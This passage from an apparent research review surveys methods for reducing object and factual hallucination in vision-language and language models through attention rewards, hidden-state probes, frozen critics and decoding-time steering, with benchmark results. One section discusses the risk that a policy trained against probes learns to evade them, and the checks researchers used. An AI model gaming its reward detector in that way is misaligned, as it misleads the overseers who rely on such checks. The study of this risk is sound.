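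Without the Grad-CAM check, 47.4% of LLaVA-1.5's COCO captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 21.3% for the full method. The other four models showed similar gaps. This suggests that attention maps alone are a poor guide, but removing the check also changed the decision rule from agreement between two maps to how much of the image the attention covers. Grad-CAM's gradients also describe the effect of a tiny change, which can differ from the effect of removing a region.

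Intervening on attention is a more direct test. Ou and colleagues took 100 GQA questions and scaled down Qwen3-VL-8B's attention to the image region containing the answer. Accuracy was 14% with normal attention, 11% at half strength, 10% at a tenth and 3% at zero. The model evidently needs some attention to the region, since removing all of it is much like covering the object, but removing nine-tenths led to only four fewer correct answers. The unmodified model's accuracy was also very low, and the experiment didn't include a comparison with an irrelevant region of the same size.

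That experiment shows that too little attention does harm, but using attention as a reward also requires that increasing it helps. There is some evidence for this from PAI, which strengthens attention to the image during generation. It reduced hallucination in captions in the VIB-Probe experiments, though those results do not include coverage.

The effect of layer choice is also puzzling. Shukla and Kira found that attention to a named object overlaps best with its true location in the middle layers, and V-STAR rewards attention in that range. But when Ou and colleagues tried different layers, rewarding attention in the last one worked best. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images, was 45.6% with the last of the 36 layers, 42.5% with layer 10 and 41.9% with layer 20. The untrained model scored 42.4%. If the reward worked mainly by improving where the model attends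 in the image, rewarding the middle layers should have worked at least as well.

### Evidence that a model sees but does not use

A model can read an image correctly but fail to use that reading later in its answer. In an example from *Faithful-MR1*, a model trained with Vision-SR1 correctly reads an angle as 55° but then uses 125° for the same angle in its calculation.

To measure how often this happens, Gemini-3-Flash listed the visual facts needed for each of 788 geometry problems. It then judged whether each answer stated a fact correctly and, if so, whether the reasoning relied on it. The last column is the product of the first two, the share of all facts that the answers both stated correctly and used. All figures are percentages.

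| Model | Facts stated | Stated facts used | Answers correct | Facts stated and used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.2 | 63.3 | 26.5 | 41.3 |
| Vision-R1 | 70.2 | 54.3 | 41.4 | 38.1 |
| Vision-SR1 | 74.6 | 49.4 | 41.8 | 36.9 |
| VPPO | 65.1 | 62.9 | 41.9 | 40.9 |
| *Faithful-MR1* | 61.3 | 66.7 | 45.1 | 40.9 |

Vision-SR1 leads to more accurate statements about the image, but its answers use only half of them. This supports the paper's claim that perceiving a fact and using it are different skills. A second claim, that accuracy depends more on use than on perception, has weaker support. VPPO raises accuracy by 15 points over the untrained model with almost no change in perception or use. The model trained with *Faithful-MR1* uses a larger share of what it states, but it also states less, so it uses about the same share of all the facts as it did before training.

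### Probes that score corrections

A hidden-state probe can estimate whether a claim is right, which attention weights do not measure. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used such probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, which they ran on text alone. A hallucination in their study is a factual claim that a web search does not support. The questions came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for long answers on subjects such as law and biology. Training and generation follow these steps:

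1. The model writes an answer. One probe marks each claim that someone could check, and another estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination.
2. When this probability is high enough, the model sees the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim and writes a short text that does so.
3. A retraction probe or a correction probe scores the text, depending on the choice. The reward multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and relevance, which the original Gemma model gives in words.

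The correction probe has the harder task, since a good correction must identify the mistake and replace it with something true. The training steers the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions so that it doesn't always choose retraction, the easier option.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web to check claims, provided the labels for all four probes. The reward is therefore computed from internal signals during training, but it still depends on the judgement of a stronger outside model. Its main advantage is lower cost. Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 if Gemini had graded every attempt.

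The probes were also better than Gemma at choosing the best of 256 interventions written by the untrained model. Their choices resolved the hallucination nearly 15 percentage points more often than the choices Gemma made by grading the texts from 1 to 10. For objects in images, however, Wang and Lai found self-asking more accurate than their hidden-state signals. But their probe learned without labels, and they used the model's probability of answering "yes" instead of asking for a grade.

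### How much of the 58% comes from training

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but training the policy directly accounts for only part of this. Out of every 100 hallucinations by the original model, the reduction breaks down as follows:

- 10 disappear because the trained model makes fewer mistakes in the first place.
- 35 disappear because the system inserts the corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate.
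- 13 disappear because the corrections and retractions themselves resolve them.

The 58% reduction also relied on best-of-32 sampling. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 interventions, a majority vote decides whether to retract or correct the claim, and the reward probe picks the best intervention of the chosen type. Without this sampling, the total reduction was only slightly smaller. Using probes during generation mattered more. When the probes flagged the untrained model's claims and its own corrections were inserted into the text, the reduction was about the same as the 31% that the trained model achieved with its corrections kept outside the answer.

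Training also improves the corrections, since the share of successful ones rose over the first 300 steps. But without probes, the trained model would reduce hallucinations by about 10% rather than 58%.

The system with probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, it fixed 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly. About one in seven of the claims it flagged was supported. Inserting the corrections also lowered the average number of claims per answer from 63.6 to 59.1, so a small part of the reduction in hallucinations may come from making fewer claims.

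### Checks on whether training fooled the probes

Training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable, because the model may learn to produce whatever the detector accepts. Prasad and colleagues limited this risk by running the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applying the reward probes to the copy's hidden states. The policy can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by rearranging its own hidden states.

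The probes chose equally good corrections whether applied to the frozen model or the trained one, which suggests that training had not changed the relevant hidden states much. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so it had not learned to avoid making claims. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

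These checks are reassuring for 360 steps of training, but the researchers say longer optimisation might still teach the model to evade the probes. The evaluation used the same Gemini setup that labelled the probes' training data, so the headline figure would not show if the policy had learned to exploit errors that Gemini and the probes share. Prasad and colleagues audited the labels by hand to reduce this risk.

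### A frozen critic for retrieval systems

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, apply a similar idea to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. One language model plays three roles, planning the query, selecting the evidence and writing the answer. Each role has a small trainable adapter, while the model underneath stays frozen. All three receive the same reward:

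$$R = \alpha\, \mathrm{F1} - \lambda H$$

F1 measures overlap with a reference answer, and $H$ is a risk score between 0 and 1 from a small neural network called the critic.

For selected attention heads, the critic measures the length of the output vector, averaged over the words of the answer. Despite the paper's title, it does not measure how much attention goes to the evidence. Jia and colleagues chose the heads and trained the critic on pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead people to repeat misconceptions. They then froze the critic.

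On RAGTruth, a benchmark for unsupported claims in retrieval-augmented generation, Jia and colleagues' system gave a smaller share of answers containing such claims than the strongest competing multi-agent system. The share was lower by 10.7 percentage points with Qwen3-8B, 5.6 with Llama3-8B and 3.3 with Llama2-13B. Accuracy also improved on average. The gap may partly reflect differences between the systems other than the reward, though the researchers report that ablations support the critic's contribution.

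TruthfulQA teaches the critic to separate true statements from false ones, but the system needs a critic that detects claims that go beyond the retrieved evidence, even when they are true. In the paper's example, the evidence gives only the year the Eiffel Tower was completed, and the answer adds the number of rivets. That number is roughly right, so a good detector of falsehoods should not penalise it. A critic for image descriptions could have the same weakness, since "the kitchen has a sink" is usually true but may not match the picture.

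Freezing the critic keeps the scoring rule fixed, but its inputs may still change. If the generator's adapter is active when the system computes the risk score, training can change the lengths of the attention heads' output vectors as well as the generated text.

### Probes as rewards in vision-language models

The probes in HALP and VIB-Probe read the internal states of vision-language models, but neither study used its probes to train a model. Li, Fan and colleagues came closer in their work on reward modelling. They trained a linear layer on frozen hidden states to judge captions, and in their DPO experiment they used a trained reward model to choose the preferred answers. This reduced hallucination only slightly more than choosing at random did, and the reward model ranked whole answers rather than individual claims.

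The design of *Features as Rewards* could carry over to images with few changes. A frozen copy of the model would process the image and the policy's caption, and a probe would score each object the caption mentions. The probe would have to do better than asking the frozen copy about each object, which already works well without labels.

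## Using internal signals while the text is being generated

A signal that detects hallucinations can also improve an answer without changing the model's weights. A separate program checks the text as the model writes it, deletes any phrase or object that scores badly, and makes the model continue differently. SAVOR's second look is a simple form of this, since it reacts to low confidence in a finished answer. PSRD and CLOSE intervene earlier, partway through a caption, using the model's own assessments of what it has written.

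### Where in a phrase errors start

To find out when their method, PSRD, should intervene, Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 500 COCO images, then split the captions into phrases at punctuation marks and conjunctions. Hallucinated words were most common at the start of each phrase. They attribute this to the model having to pick something new to describe at that point, which then constrains the words that follow.

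The pattern may partly reflect where nouns occur. The researchers measured the share of captions with a hallucinated word at each position, so a position with many object names gets a high rate even if those names are as reliable as names elsewhere. They also tested PSRD with a delay, starting each correction at a random point in the first half of the phrase. The hallucination rate on AMBER was 33.6% with delayed correction, 20.1% with immediate correction and 36.4% with none. Whatever the cause of the pattern, correction has to start early, because late correction can't remove an object that the phrase has already named.

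### A small model trained on LLaVA's verdicts

Running LLaVA on every candidate phrase would be slow, so PSRD trains a smaller model to predict whether LLaVA would label a phrase accurate. LLaVA first captions COCO training images under four conditions, which pair a clear or noisy image with either an ordinary prompt or one that invites plausible additions. It is then given the clear image with each phrase and labels the phrase as accurate or inaccurate. On 3,407 samples, these labels agreed with AMBER's evaluation tool 87.4% of the time. The reported precision and recall imply that always choosing the more common label would have agreed about 62% of the time.

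The smaller model is a version of CLIP, fine-tuned on about 400,000 phrases that LLaVA judged accurate and 40,000 that it judged hallucinated. Let $c^+$ and $c^-$ be the similarity between an image and an accurate or a hallucinated phrase about it. One of the three training losses is

$$\mathcal{L} = p^+ p^- \max(0,\; c^- - c^+ + 0.3)$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities LLaVA gave to its two verdicts. If both are 0.95, the pair gets a weight of 0.90, and if both are 0.6, it gets 0.36. Without these weights in the losses, CHAIR on AMBER was 4.7% instead of 3.9%.

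Much of PSRD's scoring ability comes from CLIP, an outside model already trained on a large collection of captioned images, although Zhang and colleagues describe the method as working without external supervision. CLIP classified 75.0% of LLaVA's AMBER sentences correctly before fine-tuning, and 80.5% after fine-tuning on LLaVA's verdicts. On M-HalDetect, its accuracy rose from 68.9% to 72.0%.

### Searching for a better phrase

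During generation, PSRD accepts a phrase if its score is above 30. It searches for one in four steps:

1. The model writes a phrase from each of its five most probable first tokens in turn, and PSRD keeps the first phrase that passes.
2. If none passes, PSRD takes the first token with the best score and has the model write the phrase again using visual contrastive decoding, which lowers the probability of words that stay likely when the image is noisy. The strength of this correction, $\alpha$, starts at 0.5.
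3. If the score rises but is still too low, PSRD assumes that it will keep rising at the same rate, estimates the strength needed to reach 30 and adds 10% to the increase. If the score doesn't rise, it tries the next-best first token.
4. If nothing passes, it keeps the best phrase from the first step.

For example, if a phrase scores 26 without the correction and 27 at $\alpha = 0.5$, the score rises by 2 for each unit of $\alpha$. Gaining the 3 points still missing would take another 1.5 units. PSRD adds 10% to that increase, making it 1.65, and tries $\alpha = 2.15$.

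The choice of first token matters most. When PSRD tried only one first token, CHAIR was 8.3–8.5%, slightly worse than with no steering. It fell to 6.7–7.3% with three and 3.9–4.1% with five.

The table gives the AMBER results in percent, before and after PSRD.

| Model | CHAIR | Coverage | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.8 → 3.9 | 51.0 → 48.2 | 36.4 → 20.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.7 → 4.7 | 49.4 → 52.0 | 28.8 → 24.1 |
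| InstructBLIP-7B | 8.4 → 4.4 | 46.4 → 47.8 | 31.1 → 20.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 7.1 → 4.7 | 55.8 → 45.3 | 37.6 → 21.1 |

On Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIRs fell from 46.3% to 10.1%, about the same as RLAIF-V achieved by training. LLaVA-NeXT also improved, but its coverage fell by more than ten points, a loss the paper calls slight.

For InstructBLIP and LLaVA-NeXT, PSRD used the scorer trained on LLaVA-1.5-7B's verdicts. InstructBLIP was poor at detecting its own hallucinations, and a scorer trained on LLaVA-NeXT's verdicts brought little improvement. The signal for these two models therefore comes entirely from other models.

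The exact size of the gain on LLaVA-1.5-7B is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues tried fourteen settings for training the scorer, and the published setting is the best of them. The CHAIR scores on AMBER ranged from 3.9% to 5.2%, all well below the original 7.8%.

### Refusing the riskiest objects

CLOSE checks objects instead of phrases and doesn't need CLIP. The first time the model names a type of object in a caption, CLOSE pauses the caption and uses self-asking to get the probability $p$ that the object is in the image. It also reads a risk score $s$ from its hidden-state probe. Since neither number has the same scale on every model, CLOSE converts both to ranks:

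$$r = 0.7\,R(1-p) + 0.3\,R(s)$$

$R$ is the fraction of earlier mentions that the value ranks above. The first mentions come from 100 to 200 unlabelled images, and CLOSE adds more after each caption. If "handbag" ranks above 95% of them on self-asking and 80% on the probe, its risk is $0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.80 = 0.905$.

The user chooses the share of mentions to refuse. At 20%, CLOSE refuses "handbag" if its combined score of 0.905 is higher than 80% of the earlier ones. In 18 test runs, the share refused stayed within 3.3 percentage points of the target. The chosen share controls how many mentions CLOSE deletes, but not how many of those deletions are correct.

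After a refusal, CLOSE deletes the word, bans every official spelling of the object and lets the model continue. If the model names a refused object again in the same sentence, CLOSE goes back to the start of the noun phrase and also bans the phrase's first token. From the fifth time on, CLOSE either ends the sentence early or deletes it.

### One refused handbag

Wang and Lai illustrate this with a photograph of a woman with a phone at a restaurant table. LLaVA-1.5-7B originally wrote that a handbag was on the floor near her, but the image has no handbag.

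With a refusal share of 20%, CLOSE accepts the person, table, phone, chairs, cups and bottles. It refuses the handbag, and the model instead writes that the cups are near the center of the table and the bottles are scattered around it. The old sentence began with "A" and the new one begins with "The", so CLOSE probably went back to the start of the noun phrase at least once. The model then mentions a clock, which was not in the original caption or the image, and CLOSE refuses that too. The whole caption takes four rollbacks.

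According to COCO's annotations, the result contains no hallucinated objects, but "bottles" is a new error because only one bottle is visible. CLOSE does not check numbers, attributes or relations.

Banning a word can also make the model write it in another form. In another caption, the model replaced a refused "bowl" with "bowel", and Qwen3-VL-8B wrote refused objects in Chinese in 83 of its 1,004 AMBER captions until the researchers restricted it to English. Banning the most probable word leaves the next most probable one, which may be a misspelling or a translation. The model's weights are frozen, so it has not learned to evade the check. CLOSE therefore uses a table of synonyms and word forms to catch rewrites. On 100 development images, 26 of LLaVA's captions mentioned a refused object again without the table, and none did with it.

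### What each extra refusal costs

The table shows the results on 500 COCO images. F1 combines coverage with the share of mentioned objects that are correct. "Real objects lost" counts correct objects mentioned in the original captions but not in the new ones. Running time is relative to ordinary generation.

| Model | Share refused | CHAIRs (%) | Hallucinations | Real objects lost | F1 | Running time |
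|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 50.0 | 431 | 0 | 82.9 | 1.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20% | 29.2 | 183 | 50 | 84.8 | 1.18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 16.2 | 92 | 144 | 82.0 | 1.19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40% | 6.6 | 35 | 276 | 76.8 | 1.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50% | 3.6 | 19 | 412 | 69.6 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 57.8 | 440 | 0 | 84.2 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20% | 31.8 | 192 | 47 | 84.7 | 1.07 |
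| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 27.8 | 160 | 104 | 82.5 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35% | 24.4 | 137 | 189 | 78.9 | 1.07 |

For LLaVA, refusing the first 20% removes 248 hallucinations and 50 real objects. Going from 20% to 30% removes 91 more hallucinations and 94 more real objects. Going from 40% to 50% removes only 16 more hallucinations but 136 more real objects.

About 26% of the objects in LLaVA's original captions were hallucinated, so refusing 40% would remove some real ones even with a perfect ranking. The best share to refuse therefore differs between models. With 35% refused, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which hallucinates less, lost 23% of its real objects, compared with 16% for Qwen3-VL-8B. CLOSE needs no labels to run, but choosing a sensible share requires some idea of how often the model hallucinates.

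Self-asking provides most of the benefit here, as it did for detection. At 20% on LLaVA, self-asking alone brought CHAIRs to 30.6%, close to the full method's 29.2%. The hidden-state probe helped more with keeping real objects, reducing the number lost from 76 to 50. Average caption length fell only from 118 to 113 tokens, so shorter captions do not explain the improvement.

### How many hallucinations were scoring errors

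The CHAIR script counted 440 hallucinations for Qwen3-VL-8B, but 127 of them are scoring errors, including 80 from the colour "orange" and 44 from words such as "seated" and "tied". Because CLOSE ignores these words, they remain in the captions after steering and make up 123 of the 137 hallucinations counted at a 35% refusal share. Without them, CHAIRs at that setting would be 2.6% instead of 24.4%.

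Many of the other 313 were not real errors either. Wang and Lai had Claude Opus 5.5, a vision-language model from Anthropic, check them against the images in two separate runs, without telling it which captions they came from. The model judged only 58 of them absent from the image in both runs. In 114 cases, the script had matched the word to the wrong object, for example by counting a "vessel sink" as a boat. Others were objects that COCO's annotators had missed, or borderline cases such as similar types of object.

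| Qwen3-VL-8B on COCO | Original | 20% refused | 28% refused | 35% refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted by the CHAIR script | 440 | 192 | 160 | 137 |
| Without the scoring errors | 313 | 67 | 38 | 14 |
| Absent from the image in both runs | 58 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Real objects lost | 0 | 47 | 104 | 189 |

The image check makes the trade-off look much worse. By the official count, refusing 20% removes about five hallucinations for each real object lost, but by the image check it removes about one. Refusing 35% instead of 20% removes 8 more confirmed hallucinations but loses 142 more real objects, which few users would want.

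The figure of 58 may be too low, because 99 objects were marked absent in at least one run. The two runs also used the same model, so they could make the same mistakes. A different model agreed with the combined verdict on 54 of 60 sampled items.

The CHAIR script also misses hallucinations outside its list of objects. In one caption, Qwen3-VL-8B replaced a refused toaster with a blender that was neither in the image nor on the list. To count these errors, Wang and Lai had Claude check all the nouns in captions for 500 AMBER images. Refusing 35% of the listed objects removed all 159 listed hallucinations, but unlisted ones rose from 153 to 210. When CLOSE checked a list of more than 21,000 nouns, 9 hallucinations of either kind remained, but the captions mentioned 24% fewer real objects than the originals.

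### Steering with external reward models

MRGD steers with scores from outside models. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, combine two of them:

$$S = w\,r_{\text{hal}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{rec}}$$

The first reward, $r_{\text{hal}}$, comes from PaliGemma, a small vision-language model that the researchers trained on preference pairs to score hallucination. The second, $r_{\text{rec}}$, estimates coverage by comparing the nouns in the caption with the objects that a separate detector finds in the image. At each step, the model generates 30 candidate sentences, and MRGD keeps the one with the highest score.

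The user can change $w$ for each request. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's results on AMBER in percent.

| Setting | CHAIR | Coverage | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.6 | 49.3 | 31.8 |
| $w = 1$ | 3.4 | 52.4 | 15.9 |
| $w = 0.75$ | 3.2 | 56.7 | 17.3 |
| $w = 0.5$ | 4.4 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| $w = 0$ | 14.8 | 64.3 | 65.0 |

At $w = 0.75$, CHAIR falls by more than half while coverage rises by 7.4 points. PSRD and CLOSE can reject text the model has written, but they do not reward the model for adding an object it left out. On COCO, the effect on coverage depends on $w$. At $w = 1$, CHAIRs falls from 48.9% to 18.2% and coverage from 81.3% to 76.0%. At $w = 0.25$, CHAIRs falls only to 32.6%, but coverage is almost unchanged at 81.6%.

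The PSRD paper compares PSRD with MRGD only at $w = 0.5$, where it lists MRGD's coverage as 62.5% and its hallucination rate as 21.9%. Mañas and colleagues report different values for both. At $w = 1$ and $w = 0.75$, MRGD does better than PSRD on all three AMBER measures.

CLOSE has a lower hallucination rate than either. With a 20% refusal rate on AMBER, CLOSE lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR from 7.7% to 2.2% and its hallucination rate from 36.0% to 9.6%, while coverage fell from 51.7% to 50.3%. VGD, a closely related method from *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026), also uses internal signals at each object mention, but its checker is trained on more than 4,000 labelled mentions. It did worse than CLOSE at nearly the same coverage (50.8%), with a CHAIR of 4.4% and a hallucination rate of 19.1%. On listed objects, steering with the model's own judgments can match or beat steering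 with external labels, but only MRGD raises coverage substantially.

### Steering or training

IRIS, which trains the model, reached an AMBER CHAIR of 2.4% and a hallucination rate of 11.3%, about the same as CLOSE. Training takes more compute at the start but adds none to each caption. Two rounds of IRIS take about 40 GPU-hours, not counting the warm-up. On AMBER, CLOSE at 20% makes LLaVA's generation 31% slower. If an ordinary caption takes three seconds on one GPU, CLOSE's extra time adds up to 40 GPU-hours after about 155,000 captions. This comparison is rough because the hardware differed, but it suggests that steering takes less GPU time for occasional use and training takes less for a busy service.

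PSRD adds both training time and generation time. Its scorer took 60 GPU-hours to train, which is more than two rounds of IRIS required, and at its usual threshold it takes about four times as long per answer as M3ID, another decoding method. Lowering the threshold makes it faster but leaves more hallucinations in the answers. MRGD needs 30 candidates for every sentence, although the model can generate them in parallel.

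Steering is easier to adjust and undo than training. A blind user may want a short description that is almost always right, while someone producing training data may prefer more detail, and one copy of the model can serve both with different settings. Turning CLOSE off restores the original output exactly. Steering also can't damage the model's other abilities, whereas IRIS's third round of training did.

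CLOSE does not improve the model itself, though. The model is still biased towards mentioning a handbag in the next restaurant photograph, and CLOSE has to intervene again. CLOSE also leaves yes/no answers unchanged because they name no objects. In a test on 8,910 POPE questions, every answer was the same with and without it. PSRD can help with such questions only indirectly, by having the model write a steered caption first and then answer with that caption in its context. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's F1 on POPE from 80.4% to 86.0%.

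In *Features as Rewards*, combining steering with training reduced hallucinations far more than training alone. For images, one could steer a model's captions and then train it to prefer them to the originals. The PSRD, CLOSE and MRGD papers do not test this. The caption pairs would need checking before training, since a steered caption can contain a new error, such as the extra bottles in the restaurant.
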